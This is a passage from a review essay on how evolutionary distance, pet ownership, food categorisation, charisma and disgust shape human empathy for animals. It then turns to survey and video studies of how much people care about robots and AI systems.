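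Ragusa also writes that computational models can reproduce people's ratings of animals' sentience and predict exceptions such as octopuses by giving extra weight to intelligence and social learning. Ragusa doesn't name any of these models. Predicting the exceptions would be impressive only if researchers had chosen the weights before seeing the ratings, because a model with weights chosen afterwards could fit almost any ranking.

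Ragusa's narrative review presents no new data, so its claims depend on the studies it cites, and it overstates the evidence from brain imaging. Ragusa claims that the brain responds more strongly to suffering mammals than to suffering reptiles or insects, but cites only a study by Cao and colleagues on racial bias in responses to human pain. Ragusa also says that perception and emotion are more closely linked in the brain when people watch familiar mammals groom or play, but gives no source.

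Imaging studies of animal suffering don't show empathy simply declining with evolutionary distance. Vanutelli and Balconi describe an experiment by Franklin and colleagues in which participants viewed humans and dogs in pain. Both activated the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate, two regions that respond to other people's suffering. Human suffering produced more activity in areas involved in taking another's perspective, while the anterior insula responded more strongly to dogs. The dogs may have provoked more emotion, or their suffering may have been less familiar and attracted more attention.

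The viewer's values also matter. In *The Brain Functional Networks Associated to Human and Animal Suffering*, Filippi, Riccitelli and colleagues (2010) scanned 20 omnivores, 19 vegetarians and 21 vegans while they looked at unpleasant scenes involving humans or animals. The vegetarians and vegans had chosen their diets for ethical reasons. According to Vanutelli and Balconi, they showed more activity than omnivores in areas related to empathy whether humans or animals were suffering, and their activity in these areas was greater for animals than for humans. Their moral concern may have changed how they responded, or people who respond strongly to animals may be more likely to stop eating them.

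A later experiment by the same team compared mouth movements by humans, monkeys and pigs. The dietary groups differed in their brain responses to the monkeys but not to the pigs, which Vanutelli and Balconi interpret as a sign that relatedness matters. Because the experiment included only two non-human species, the difference could just as easily come from the shape of the face.

### How to separate the explanations

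The explanations can all be partly right, so researchers need to find out how much each contributes. The experiment in *Solidarity with Animals* used pictures of animals that people saw as similar to humans, animals they saw as different, and urban architecture as a control. An effect of such pictures could come from resemblance, relatedness, familiarity or the belief that the animals have minds, so comparing animals that look more or less human isn't enough to separate the explanations.

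Better tests would hold evolutionary distance constant and change one other factor at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts if no other explanation applies.

| Comparison | Humanlike cues | Echoing states | Belief in a mind | Familiarity and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two little-known, calm protostomes, one with large eyes and one with no visible face | More empathy for the one with eyes | Little difference, because neither shows distress | No difference if people think both feel equally | No difference |
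| A crab with an injured leg, or the same crab with an injured antenna | No difference | Stronger response to the injured leg | No difference if both injuries seem equally painful | No difference |
| An unfamiliar fish that researchers describe as highly sentient, or the same fish described as barely sentient | No difference | No difference in immediate bodily responses | More empathy after the first description | No difference |
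| A sea urchin before and after someone has looked after it for months | No difference | Some increase, because closeness makes echoing easier | Increase only if the person comes to see more of a mind in it | Increase |

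## Pets, food animals, charismatic species and feared species

Dogs, wolves, pigs and cattle are equally distant from humans, at about 95 million years, so distance alone cannot explain why people feel differently about them. Prato-Previde and colleagues note that people in Western countries find the idea of eating a dog intolerable and worry less about the welfare of pigs and cows than about that of pets. Cases like these come close to the tests just described, because distance stays the same while something else changes. For dogs and pigs, the difference is mostly in how people live with the animal and what they use it for. For tigers, oaks and ticks, it is in the species' own traits and reputation.

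### Saving a pet instead of a person

Topolski, Weaver and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing between the Emotional Dog and the Rational Pal*, asked 573 people to imagine that a bus was about to hit a pet and a person, and that they had time to save only one. The person was first a foreign tourist, then someone closer to the participant each time. Participants went through the series once for their own pet and once for someone else's, and those without a pet imagined having one. The table shows the percentage who chose the pet, combining the paper's separate figures for women and men.

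| Person in danger | Chose own pet | Chose someone else's pet |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign tourist | 40% | 13% |
| Stranger from home town | 37% | 11% |
| Distant cousin | 23% | 7% |
| Best friend | 9% | 3% |
| Grandparent | 4% | 2% |
| Sibling | 3% | 3% |

Topolski and colleagues say in their text that 2.3 per cent of participants overall chose their own pet over a grandparent. That can't be right if, as they also report, 4.8 per cent of women and 2.8 per cent of men did so.

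Participants were about three times as likely to choose their own pet over the tourist as to choose someone else's. Other people's pets are presumably much the same species, so evolutionary distance can't explain the difference. The reasons people gave also suggest that the relationship matters. Of those who explained why they chose their pet, 60 per cent mentioned their bond with it. Another 27 per cent shifted responsibility elsewhere, for example by saying that the tourist should have been smart enough to get out of the way. Only 2 per cent appealed to the value of animal life.

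Emotional closeness fits participants' answers better than shared genes do. They were much less willing to sacrifice a best friend for their pet than to sacrifice a distant cousin, even though a best friend is usually no more closely related to us than a tourist is. Topolski and colleagues instead attribute the answers to kin selection, with pets as "psychological kin" who get lower priority once real relatives are in danger. The fixed order of the questions may have exaggerated the pattern, since participants could see that each question named someone closer to them than the last.

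The 40 per cent figure is probably too high for the general population. Topolski and colleagues recruited some participants through a social website for pet owners, and 92 per cent of the sample had owned a pet. About two-thirds were women, who chose their pet over the tourist more often than men did (45 against 30 per cent). Nobody knows how many people would make the same choice in a real emergency. *1 in 5 Dog Owners Will Save a Puppy’s Life Over Yours* (Dillion, Devine and Gray, 2025) gives a lower figure for saving a puppy.

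Fleischman, in *Animal Ethics and Evolutionary Psychology*, writes that people's preference for human lives often reverses when the animal is their pet. This slightly overstates the result, since 60 per cent still saved the tourist. Fleischman also cites an experiment by Petrinovich and colleagues in which participants usually saved one human rather than several endangered animals, such as gorillas. Gorillas are much more closely related to us than dogs or cats are. A personal bond therefore seems able to outweigh a large difference in evolutionary distance, although the two experiments differed in too many ways to show how large a difference it can outweigh.

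Topolski and colleagues don't report their results by kind of pet, so a goldfish might have scored much lower than a dog. Even among pet species, the 734 people in the survey rated mammals' abilities highest and invertebrates' lowest. Faunalytics adds that, for every class of animal, participants gave their lowest ratings to attachment to the owner. They expected more attachment from animals they thought more intelligent. People who doubt that a snake can bond with them may put less into the relationship. Keeping a snake as a pet could therefore raise concern for it but still leave it at a disadvantage to a mammal. However, participants rated species in general, not animals they had lived with.

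### Dogs and people as victims

In the bus scenario, saving the pet meant letting a person die. Levin, Arluke and Irvine (2017) removed that conflict in *Are People More Disturbed by Dog or Human Suffering?* by giving each undergraduate an invented news report about the brutal beating of either a human infant, a human adult, a puppy or an adult dog. According to Faunalytics' *Comparing Reactions To Human And Dog Suffering*, the students then rated how strongly they felt 16 emotions, and six of these, including "sympathetic" and "tender", made up the empathy score.

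The infant received the highest empathy score and the adult human the lowest. The puppy and the adult dog both scored significantly higher than the adult human, and only the infant scored significantly higher than the adult dog. Overall, the victim's age had a significant effect on empathy, but its species did not. Levin and colleagues report a sample of 256 students, whereas Faunalytics gives 240.

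Levin and colleagues had predicted that vulnerability would matter more than species. They suggest that students saw the adult human as able to escape or fight back, but saw dogs of any age much as they would a child. This fits the finding that age mattered for human victims but not for dogs. Dogs may therefore owe part of their advantage to their dependence on people, which pigs and rats could share, but dogs were the only animals in the experiment. Faunalytics' *Empathy For Humans And Empathy For Animals Compared* describes three similar experiments in which people showed about as much empathy for abused animals that needed medical attention as for humans in the same situation.

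The score mostly measures forms of compassion. A student who felt great tenderness for the beaten dog might still have found the beaten adult much easier to understand.

### Domestication as selection for care

People have also changed dogs. If early dog keepers fed, protected or bred from the animals they found most appealing, the traits that made them appealing would have become more common, even if nobody intended it. Dogs' ancestors separated from those of living wolves roughly 33,000 years ago, about 0.03 per cent of the time since the dog and human lineages split. Domestication can therefore change how much care an animal attracts without changing its evolutionary distance from humans.

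Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, proposed that selection of this kind shaped dogs' eyebrows. A small muscle lifts the inner end of the brow. This movement makes the eyes look larger and more like an infant's, and it resembles a face people make when sad. The researchers dissected six dogs and four wolves. Every dog except a Siberian husky had the muscle, but the wolves had only a small tendon or a few fibres. The researchers also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine captive wolves for about two minutes each while a stranger faced them. The dogs raised their inner brows a median of 10 times and the wolves twice, and only dogs made the most intense movements.

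An earlier study by Waller and colleagues found that the more often shelter dogs made this movement, the sooner they found new homes. No other facial movement had the same effect. If adopted dogs also leave more offspring, people may still be selecting for the expression, although many shelters sterilize the dogs they rehome.

Later dissections undermined part of this account. Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Coyotes can do ‘puppy dog eyes’ too*, examined ten coyotes and found that the muscle was as well developed as in dogs. Interbreeding is an unlikely explanation, because the four coyotes whose ancestry they could determine had no significant dog ancestry. Other researchers have described the muscle in African wild dogs, tigers and horses. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest that the common ancestor of dogs, wolves and coyotes had the muscle, and that grey wolves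 lost it. Sexton, Diogo and colleagues (2024), in *Raising an Eye at Facial Muscle Morphology in Canids*, also conclude that dogs' facial muscles don't seem to be unique to them.

The movement may not have evolved as a signal to people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which dogs raised their inner brows more when a machine gave them food with nobody present than when an attentive person did. The brow moved with the eyes in 94 per cent of cases.

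People may still respond to the expression. Selection can favour a muscle that already exists, or make animals use it more, and the shelter result doesn't depend on where the muscle came from. That result is only a correlation, though, and dogs that look up at visitors may be friendlier in other ways. Kaminski and colleagues also cite an experiment with stuffed toys that differed only around the eyes. Children and adults preferred the toys with visible whites, as in human eyes. Toys have no evolutionary history, so this preference must come from how they look.

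### The oxytocin loop and its problems

In 2015, Nagasawa and colleagues measured oxytocin, a hormone involved in the bond between mothers and infants, in the urine of dogs and their owners before and after they spent 30 minutes together. It rose in dogs that gazed at their owners for a long time and in those owners, but not in hand-raised wolves or their owners. Nagasawa's team concluded that dogs and humans had evolved a loop in which gazing raises oxytocin and oxytocin encourages more gazing. In *Oxytocin-Gaze Positive Loop and the Coevolution of Human-Dog Bonds* (2015), Fiset and Plourde praised the first experiment as elegant.

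Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016), in a commentary also titled *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human–dog bonds*, reanalysed the data and were less convinced. Women made up 82 per cent of the dog owners but only 55 per cent of the wolf owners. Oxytocin rose in women with either kind of animal and stayed the same or fell slightly in men, so the difference between dogs and wolves could have come from the owners' sex. Nagasawa and colleagues had found a significant correlation between gaze and oxytocin in dog owners and none in wolf owners, but hadn't tested whether the two correlations differed. Kekecs and colleagues did, and found no significant difference. With only 11 wolves, the study would have missed a correlation as strong as the one in dog owners 71 per cent of the time.

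Newer experiments have given mixed results. Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship*, had 20 women spend 15 minutes stroking and talking to their own dog, a dog they knew less well, or a toy dog. Overall, oxytocin didn't rise in the women or their dogs, and which partner they had made no difference. Gnanadesikan, King and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of human-animal interaction on salivary and urinary oxytocin*, studied 55 children. Oxytocin in the children's saliva fell over time in every condition, but output was higher with a dog than when they played alone. Oxytocin in their urine hardly changed. It rose in the children's pet dogs but fell in the unfamiliar dog.

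That last contrast suggests that a dog's history with a particular person matters. *Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs’ increased oxytocin release* (Wirobski, Range and colleagues, 2021) likewise attributes the response to experience. The hormone studies therefore give little support to the idea that domestication created a special chemical bond between dogs and people. They also don't measure empathy, which could differ between dogs and wolves even if oxytocin didn't.

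### Dogs, pigs and mice

Pigs are domestic animals too, so domestication alone doesn't guarantee sympathy. Goñi-Balentziaga, Ortega-Saez and colleagues (2022), in *A survey on the use of mice, pigs, dogs and monkeys*, asked people in Spain whether they accepted medical research on each animal if it produced new information about human health. Among the 285 who had never worked with laboratory animals, just over a quarter objected to research on mice, just under 40 per cent to research on pigs, almost half to research on dogs, and just over half to research on monkeys.

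Divergence time fits these answers poorly, although Goñi-Balentziaga and colleagues conclude that the "phylogenetic scale" is an important factor. Mice are slightly closer to humans than dogs and pigs are, yet they drew the fewest objections. Dogs drew almost as many as monkeys, even though monkeys are much closer to us. The researchers suggest that pigs drew fewer objections than dogs because Spaniards see them as farm animals. They point out that a petition against a toxicity study on beagles gathered more than a million signatures, while the first transplant of a modified pig heart into a human, announced a month earlier, provoked no comparable protest. However, the transplant was meant to save a patient's life, which may have made it easier to accept.

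People who do such research seem aware of the difference. More than 90 per cent of those working with dogs or monkeys said they never discussed their job outside their immediate social circle, compared with just under 40 per cent of those working with mice or pigs.

Almost everyone in the British poll agreed that both dogs and pigs can feel pain, so a belief that pigs can't doesn't explain why people favour dogs. But a yes-or-no question doesn't measure how much people think an animal can suffer, and calling an animal food can change that. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian tested this in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing of animals* (2011). Participants read about a tree kangaroo in a distant country. Those who learned that local people used it as food thought it less capable of suffering than other participants did, and showed less moral concern for it.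 Whether humans had killed the animal made no difference.

This evidence is unusually clear because everyone read about the same species, so its ancestry and appearance stayed the same and only its category changed. Few participants can have eaten tree kangaroo, so they probably weren't justifying having eaten it themselves. They may have thought of it as they usually think of food animals, or assumed that people would avoid eating an animal that suffers a great deal.

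Personal interest also seems to matter. Piazza and Loughnan (2016), in *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, varied what they told people about the intelligence of pigs, tapirs and an invented animal. This affected how much moral standing people gave the tapir and the invented animal, but not the pig. Piazza and Loughnan argue that people disregard an animal's intelligence when taking it seriously would threaten their diet. But people also have firmer opinions about pigs than about tapirs, so new information might change those opinions less even if nobody ate pork. Giving people the same information about dogs would help to separate these explanations, since dogs are familiar but most Westerners don't eat them.

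People care about animals and also enjoy eating them, a conflict psychologists call the "meat paradox". According to Prato-Previde and colleagues, people may avoid thinking about the killing or deny that the animals can suffer. They can do either and still correctly read an animal in front of them. In a study of British adults, Piazza and colleagues found that avoiding meats such as chicken was linked more strongly to sharing animals' emotions than to understanding them.

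An animal's category also varies between societies. Prato-Previde and colleagues note that people in China and Vietnam keep dogs and cats as pets but also eat them. Even in the West, people abandon, neglect or needlessly put down large numbers of pets. The special treatment of dogs therefore depends partly on local custom and partly on whether someone cares about that particular dog.

### Charisma and conservation money

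Conservationists call a species charismatic if it readily attracts public interest and support. Tigers are an example, since many people will pay to protect them. Researchers have linked preferences among species to beauty, body size and apparent vulnerability, and a large, dangerous animal can be as popular as a small, cute one.

In *Human preferences for species conservation* (2017), Colléony, Clayton and colleagues looked at which animals people chose to sponsor through a zoo. Charisma influenced their choices more than whether the species was endangered. Donors spend real money on these choices, but they may pick an animal because they want its picture on a certificate or have promised a child that particular animal.

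To find the most charismatic species, Albert, Luque and Courchamp (2018) combined surveys with counts of the animals shown on zoo websites and in publicity for animated films. *The twenty most charismatic species* ranks the tiger first, followed by the lion and the elephant. Eighteen of the 20 are mammals, and the other two are the great white shark and the crocodile. No invertebrate made the list, so charisma does decline with evolutionary distance to some extent. But the pattern doesn't hold among the mammals, since the gorilla, our closest relative in the top ten, came tenth, behind several big cats and two bears. Zoos and film studios also help to make animals popular, so the ranking partly measures the publicity that produces charisma.

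Conservation spending is similarly uneven. In *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported*, Guénard, Hughes and colleagues (2025) analysed about 14,600 projects over 25 years. Vertebrates received 83 per cent of the money, and plants and invertebrates about 6.6 per cent each. If funding followed the decline in empathy with evolutionary distance, vertebrates would receive the most, as they do, but invertebrates would receive more than plants, because insects and snails are much closer to us than any plant. Sympathy is only one influence on these budgets. Biologists know far more about the needs of threatened mammals than about those of threatened beetles, and protecting a tiger's forest costs more than protecting a snail's pond.

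### The octopus, the oak and the white shark

Octopuses and mealworms are equally distant relatives of humans, but both the public and animal researchers are far more willing to believe that octopuses can feel. Octopuses have large, camera-like eyes and solve problems in ways that people recognise as clever. British law now recognises octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient, so a distantly related animal can gain protection when people accept the evidence about its mind.

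It is less clear that people feel they understand octopuses. The 52-species study included a cuttlefish, a close relative, but no octopus. The evidence of pain may have been enough to win support for the law, so changing people's beliefs about what an animal can feel may make them more willing to help it, even if they don't feel they understand it.

The oak shows this separation more clearly, because people judged it on both questions and only its compassion score stood out from those of other plants. Miralles and colleagues suggest that its size, slow growth, long life and symbolic importance may explain this, or that its upright shape vaguely resembles a human figure. The shape explanation is the weakest, because a humanlike shape should have raised the oak's empathy score too. People can want to preserve something for its age or symbolic importance, such as an old building, without supposing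 that it has feelings.

The white shark's compassion score was also higher than expected from its empathy score and its distance from humans. Like the oak, it is large, and earlier research had linked body size to people's preferences among vertebrates. Some participants may also have known that white sharks are threatened, and the species' place among the 20 most charismatic suggests that many people admire it. The study can't separate these explanations, because participants chose only which of two lives to spare. It also can't show that danger itself is attractive, since a photographed shark poses no threat.

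### Ticks, snakes, spiders and rats

The tick had the lowest compassion score in the study, well below the other low-scoring species. Indifference alone doesn't explain the gap, because someone equally indifferent to ticks and jellyfish would choose the tick about half the time when the two appeared together. Participants must have been choosing against the tick fairly consistently, so Miralles and colleagues suspect antipathy and not just a lack of compassion.

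People have good reason to dislike ticks, which feed on blood and spread disease. But white sharks can be dangerous too, so danger alone can't explain the tick's score. Disgust may be part of the difference. Fear makes people want to escape things that could hurt them, while disgust makes them avoid contact with things that could contaminate them. Someone who fears sharks can still want them to live in the ocean, away from people, but few people want ticks to live anywhere. Comparing one shark with one tick isn't enough to establish this explanation, particularly as the two also differ enormously in size.

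Many people find spiders frightening or disgusting. The 52-species study included one, at the same evolutionary distance as the tick, but Miralles and colleagues don't list it among the striking mismatches between empathy and compassion. Either a general dislike of spiders has little effect on choices about sparing their lives, or it lowers empathy and compassion together. Photographs may also provoke less fear than live spiders.

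Fear of snakes seems particularly easy to learn. In *Observational conditioning of fear to fear-relevant versus fear-irrelevant stimuli in rhesus monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) showed laboratory-raised monkeys videos of other monkeys that appeared to be afraid of toy snakes or of artificial flowers. The viewers learned to fear the snakes but not the flowers. If humans share this readiness, snakes should attract less concern than turtles, which are equally distant from us. But people who fear a snake can still believe that it has feelings. Someone who backs away from a hissing snake may be quite confident that it is angry.

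The surveys in Curitiba and Clermont-Ferrand found that people dislike rats and also doubt that they have feelings. Disgust could lead people to think less of a rat's mind, and so could the long use of rats in laboratories and the wish to kill them without guilt. Squirrels would make a useful comparison because they are also rodents, equally distant from us and fairly similar in size, but people tend to watch them in parks rather than trap them as they do rats.

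### Understanding, belief and willingness to help

The table compares beings at the same evolutionary distance and shows what researchers have measured for each. No comparison has results in all three columns.

| Comparison | Felt understanding | Belief that it feels | Willingness to help or protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scallop and other protostomes | Lower for the scallop | – | – |
| Own pet and someone else's | – | – | Much higher for own pet |
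| Dog and pig | – | Almost equal for pain | Higher for the dog |
| Tree kangaroo, described as food or not | – | Lower when described as food | Lower when described as food |
| Octopus and mealworm | – | Higher for the octopus | – |
| Oak and other plants | About equal | – | Higher for the oak |
| Tick and other protostomes | About equal | – | Lower for the tick |

In the table, felt understanding clearly changes only for the scallop, which differs from the other cases in having no visible face or limbs. For the oak and the tick, only willingness to help changes. The same is probably true of the dog and the pig, whose faces are fairly easy to read, but nobody has yet given people the photograph test with domestic animals. Owners may well feel they understand their own pet better than a stranger's, since they have had years of practice with it.

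These exceptions show that other factors also affect empathy, but they don't overturn its decline with evolutionary distance. Comparisons between equally distant animals can't contradict that pattern, because they don't test the effect of distance. The pattern would be wrong only if distant groups as a whole attracted more concern than close ones, and even among pets and charismatic species, mammals attract more concern than other animals.

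The exceptions may also contribute to the decline in empathy with evolutionary distance. The most familiar pets and most of the celebrated wild animals are mammals, so affection and publicity could make the preference for mammals stronger than resemblance alone would. Miralles and colleagues left out domestic animals, so dogs and cats could not raise the mammals' scores directly, but people's fondness for dogs might still extend to foxes and wolves.

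It also means that the 52-species study can't measure the effect of being a pet. Adding dogs, wolves, pigs and wild boar would give a first estimate. All four are equally distant from humans, so any gap between dogs and wolves would have to come from domestication, familiarity or companionship, and any gap between pigs and wild boar from domestication, familiarity or use as food. If the dog's lead over the wolf were much larger than the pig's lead over the boar when people chose which animal to save, but not when they chose which one they understand, the most likely reason would be the way people live with these animals.

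## How much people feel for robots and AI systems

Researchers have asked people what they believe and feel about machines, sometimes in questionnaires that also covered animals, and have recorded viewers' faces while they watched someone abuse a robot.

### Machines and animals on one scale

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 American adults to rate 26 entities. Fourteen were AI systems, from ChatGPT to a robotic puppy called Jennie. The others were an adult human, a toddler, a chimpanzee, a cat, a chicken, a crab, an ant, a river, a corporation, a hard drive, a rock and a plate. Each participant saw pictures and two-sentence descriptions of 13 of the 26, so nearly 500 people rated each one.

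All ratings ran from 0 to 100. Two questions measured "agency", or how far participants thought the entity could plan and control itself. Two measured "experience", or how far they thought it could feel pain and pleasure, which is the measure of attributed sentience. Two more measured moral standing, through how wrong participants thought it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern they thought it deserved.

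| Rating | Lowest object | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Lowest non-human animal | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Rock, 4 | Jennie, 22 | Cicero, 39 | Chicken, about level with Cicero | 94 |
| Pleasure and pain | Plate, 4 | Roomba, 5 | Jennie, 17 | Ant, far above Jennie | 97 |
| Moral standing | Rock, 12 | Roomba, 18 | Jennie, 36 | Ant, above Jennie | 95 |

Roomba is a robot vacuum cleaner, and Cicero is a program that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. Participants rated all the AI systems as having more agency than the inanimate objects but less than the ant. The animals' agency ratings didn't follow evolutionary distance. For example, participants gave ants more agency than chickens, perhaps because the description of ants mentioned that they build nests together and defend their colony. Toddlers also scored low on agency, about level with Cicero.

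The next table ranks entities by feeling and by moral standing, from highest to lowest. Entities in the same cell had similar scores or fell in the same broad range.

| Order | Pleasure and pain | Moral standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans and animals | Humans, animals, river, corporation |
| 2 | Corporation | Jennie, Sophia (a humanoid robot) |
| 3 | Jennie | Spot (a four-legged industrial robot), Tesla's self-driving car |
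| 4 | Sophia, Replika (a companion chatbot) | ChatGPT, Replika, Wysa (a mental health chatbot) |
| 5 | The other 11 AI systems, river, hard drive, rock, plate | Siri, Alexa, Cicero, AlphaZero (a chess and Go program) |
| 6 | – | Roomba, hard drive |
| 7 | – | Rock, plate |

The remaining two systems, AgentGPT, which carries out tasks, and DALL-E, which generates images, came somewhere between Spot and Roomba on moral standing.

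ChatGPT's rating for pleasure and pain didn't differ significantly from the rock's. Enough people rated each entity for the study to detect small differences, so participants seem to have thought that ChatGPT feels about as little as a rock.

An animal or human shape seems to raise a robot's ratings. Jennie, which looks like a real puppy and responds to touch, came first among the AI systems for both feeling and moral standing, and Sophia was close behind. Spot has four legs but no face, and people gave it moral standing without attributing much feeling to it. Ladak and colleagues point out that the four AI systems with the highest moral standing all have physical bodies. But a body can't be enough, because Roomba has one and came last.

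Price is another possible explanation, since a Tesla or a Spot costs far more than a Roomba, and harming one would also harm its owner. Ladak and colleagues looked into this and thought it unlikely, but their questions didn't ask participants to set aside the owner's loss.

Beliefs about feeling accounted for only part of the differences in moral standing. Among the AI systems, a rating 10 points higher for pleasure and pain was associated with about 4 more points of moral standing, and a rating 10 points higher for agency with about 2 more. Together, the two ratings explained about 18 per cent of the variation in moral standing. The river scored well above every AI system on moral standing, although participants thought it felt almost nothing. People seem to value the river and the oak for other reasons.

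People were more willing to hold machines morally responsible for harm than to feel responsible for the machines. The Tesla scored 55 on questions about moral responsibility for harm, about the same as the chimpanzee.

Ladak and colleagues also describe earlier studies of this kind. In 2007, Gray and colleagues found that people rated a sociable robot's agency between a young chimpanzee's and a five-year-old child's, but its capacity for feeling close to a dead person's. Participants in a later study by Jacobs and colleagues gave each of eight real AI systems less agency than a frog. The studies used different machines, so their results don't show a trend, but ratings of capacity for feeling have stayed low while ratings of agency have varied widely.

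### Concern for AI in a national survey

Ladak and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific, a website many researchers use to find people for online studies. Its users may be less concerned about AI than other Americans. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares 1,510 Prolific users with 1,099 people from survey panels that represent the American population more closely. Both groups took the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in late 2024. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has run the survey since 2021.

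| Answer in the 2024 wave | Representative sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient robots or AI systems already exist | 17% | 11% |
| Not sure | 38% | 25% |
| They do not exist | 45% | 64% |
| Mental abilities of current AI (0 to 100) | 46 | 41 |

The Prolific users also expressed less moral concern for AI, and differences in age, sex, politics and experience with AI explained little of this gap. The 26-entity study may therefore have underestimated how much the American public cares about machines. It could also have overestimated how much more the public cares about animals than about machines, since the Prolific sample included about twice as many vegetarians and vegans.

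The average of 46 for mental abilities is much higher than the single-digit ratings that most AI systems received for pleasure and pain, but only half of the AIMS questions behind it are about emotions and feelings. The other half are about analytical thinking and rationality, so an AI system that people consider brilliant but unfeeling could score 50.

The figure of 17 per cent is well below the 44 per cent of British people who thought mealworms can feel pain, though people attribute pain more readily than sentience. On the other hand, participants could answer yes to the AI question if they thought even one existing system was sentient.

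The survey's earlier waves compared AI directly with animals. In 2021, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) asked 1,232 American adults whether sentient AI systems, animals and the environment each "deserve to be included in the moral circle". Of those with an opinion, 48 per cent agreed for sentient AI, and average agreement was significantly higher for both animals and the environment. The 2023 wave, with 1,169 people, again found clear differences. Whether people were judging AI, animals or the environment accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their answers (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023).

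The survey defined sentient AI systems as those that can have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering, so doubt about whether today's machines feel should have mattered less than in the 26-entity study. People still ranked AI below animals. Some may have been unable to take the idea of a suffering machine seriously, and others may have thought that a machine's suffering matters less, as British participants apparently did with flies.

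A second question asked whether the welfare of each group is one of the most important social issues "in the world today". In 2021, only about a quarter of people agreed that AI welfare is. This comparison is weaker, because people who believe that sentient machines don't yet exist have no reason to call AI welfare an urgent problem, even if they would care a lot about such machines once they existed.

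People supported general principles much more than personal action. In 2021, 75 per cent of those with an opinion agreed that sentient AI systems deserve respect, but Pauketat and colleagues found little willingness to join a demonstration against their mistreatment. They also warn that a questionnaire devoted almost entirely to sentient AI may make people more likely to agree.

The survey also covers 11 kinds of AI. According to Ladak and colleagues, people expressed the most concern for exact digital copies of human brains and for humanlike robots, followed by digital copies of animal brains and animal-like robots. They expressed the least concern for video game characters. But a robot's role seems to matter as well as its shape. In 2023, Pauketat and colleagues found no significant difference in concern between animal-like companion robots and humanlike robots that work in shops. Concern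 for animal-like companions had also risen significantly since 2021, while most other answers had changed little.

In 2021, exposure to news and stories about AI predicted five of six measures of moral consideration, but owning a robot or AI device predicted none. Experience with machines therefore doesn't seem to have quite the effect that familiarity with pets might suggest. News and stories may make people care, or people who already care may seek them out. People who gave animals more moral consideration also tended to give AI more, so caring about one doesn't seem to come at the expense of the other.

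### Watching someone hurt a robot

Films of robots in trouble come closer to measuring affective empathy than questionnaires about moral concern, which give people time to reason. In 2009, Riek and colleagues showed people film clips of humans mistreating characters that ranged from a robot vacuum cleaner to robots that looked almost human. Viewers empathized more with the more humanlike characters.

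Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of 14 people who watched videos of a human, a dinosaur-shaped robot and a box, each treated either affectionately or violently. Affection toward the human and the robot produced similar activity in brain regions involved in emotion. In the violent videos, brain activity suggested more concern for the human than for the robot. The scans suggest that a robot can trigger some of the same emotional processes as a person. But with only 14 people, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences in the affectionate scenes.

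Mattiassi and colleagues (2021) showed university students clips of mistreated humans, animals, robots and objects, and found that empathy differed with the type of victim. The emotions students attributed to the victims didn't always match the feelings such clips had produced in viewers in earlier work, and familiarity with household robots affected how closely the two matched.

In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 201 people to watch one of three 35-second videos of a person abusing a robot. Webcam software counted brief expressions of anger on the viewers' faces, and the viewers then rated their own emotions. The table gives the averages.

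| Robot | What happened to it | Perceived humanness | Reported anger | Reported guilt | Angry expressions per viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-legged, like a spider | A person broke off its legs one by one | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.01 |
| Two-legged | People kicked and pushed it until it fell | 2.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid | People struck, shoved and taunted it | 2.8 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 0.06 |

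Both walking robots provoked significantly more anger than the spider robot. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, only the two-legged robot provoked significantly more guilt than the spider, although they say both did. The difference in guilt between the humanoid and the spider was 0.45 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.13 to 1.04), so it could have been zero.

The facial results are even less certain. The two-legged robot drew fewer than one angry expression for every two viewers, and a few very expressive people could have produced most of them. People also reported nearly the same anger for both walking robots, so it is hard to see why the two-legged one would have angered them so much more.

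The videos differed in how people treated the robots as well as in the robots' shapes. Several viewers thought that pulling a machine's legs off one at a time was an engineering test, while laughing at a robot and kicking it looks like bullying. The spider robot was damaged the most but provoked the least anger, which suggests that viewers weren't responding just to the amount of harm. But they might have been responding to the people's apparent motives as much as to the robot's body. Filming the same act against all three robots would be a fairer test of whether body shape matters.

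The later paper *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) seems to analyse the same 201 people. It divides them by whether they put more weight on care and fairness or on loyalty, authority and purity. The first group was more willing to be physically near the robots, and people in this group who saw a walking robot expressed the strongest sorrow and anger in their written answers. But the numerical ratings showed no significant difference in how robot shape affected the two groups, so the evidence for such a difference comes mostly from the researchers' interpretation of the written answers.

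Newer results suggest that people can also sympathize with a machine that has no visible limbs. In *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), participants reported similar sympathy for a robot (4.0) and a smart speaker (3.7), but significantly less for a tablet (3.1). On average, they also rated the speaker as the most badly mistreated. The speaker might have seemed more like a social partner than the tablet because people are used to talking to smart speakers. However, the type of device explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in sympathy, which varied far more from person to person than between devices.

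### Feeling sorry for something that doesn't feel

Many people who watched the abuse videos felt bad for a machine they believed couldn't feel anything. One who saw the spider robot wrote, "It is morally acceptable, I still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain." Another, who saw one of the walking robots, wrote, "I did feel bad, but that robot has no feelings."

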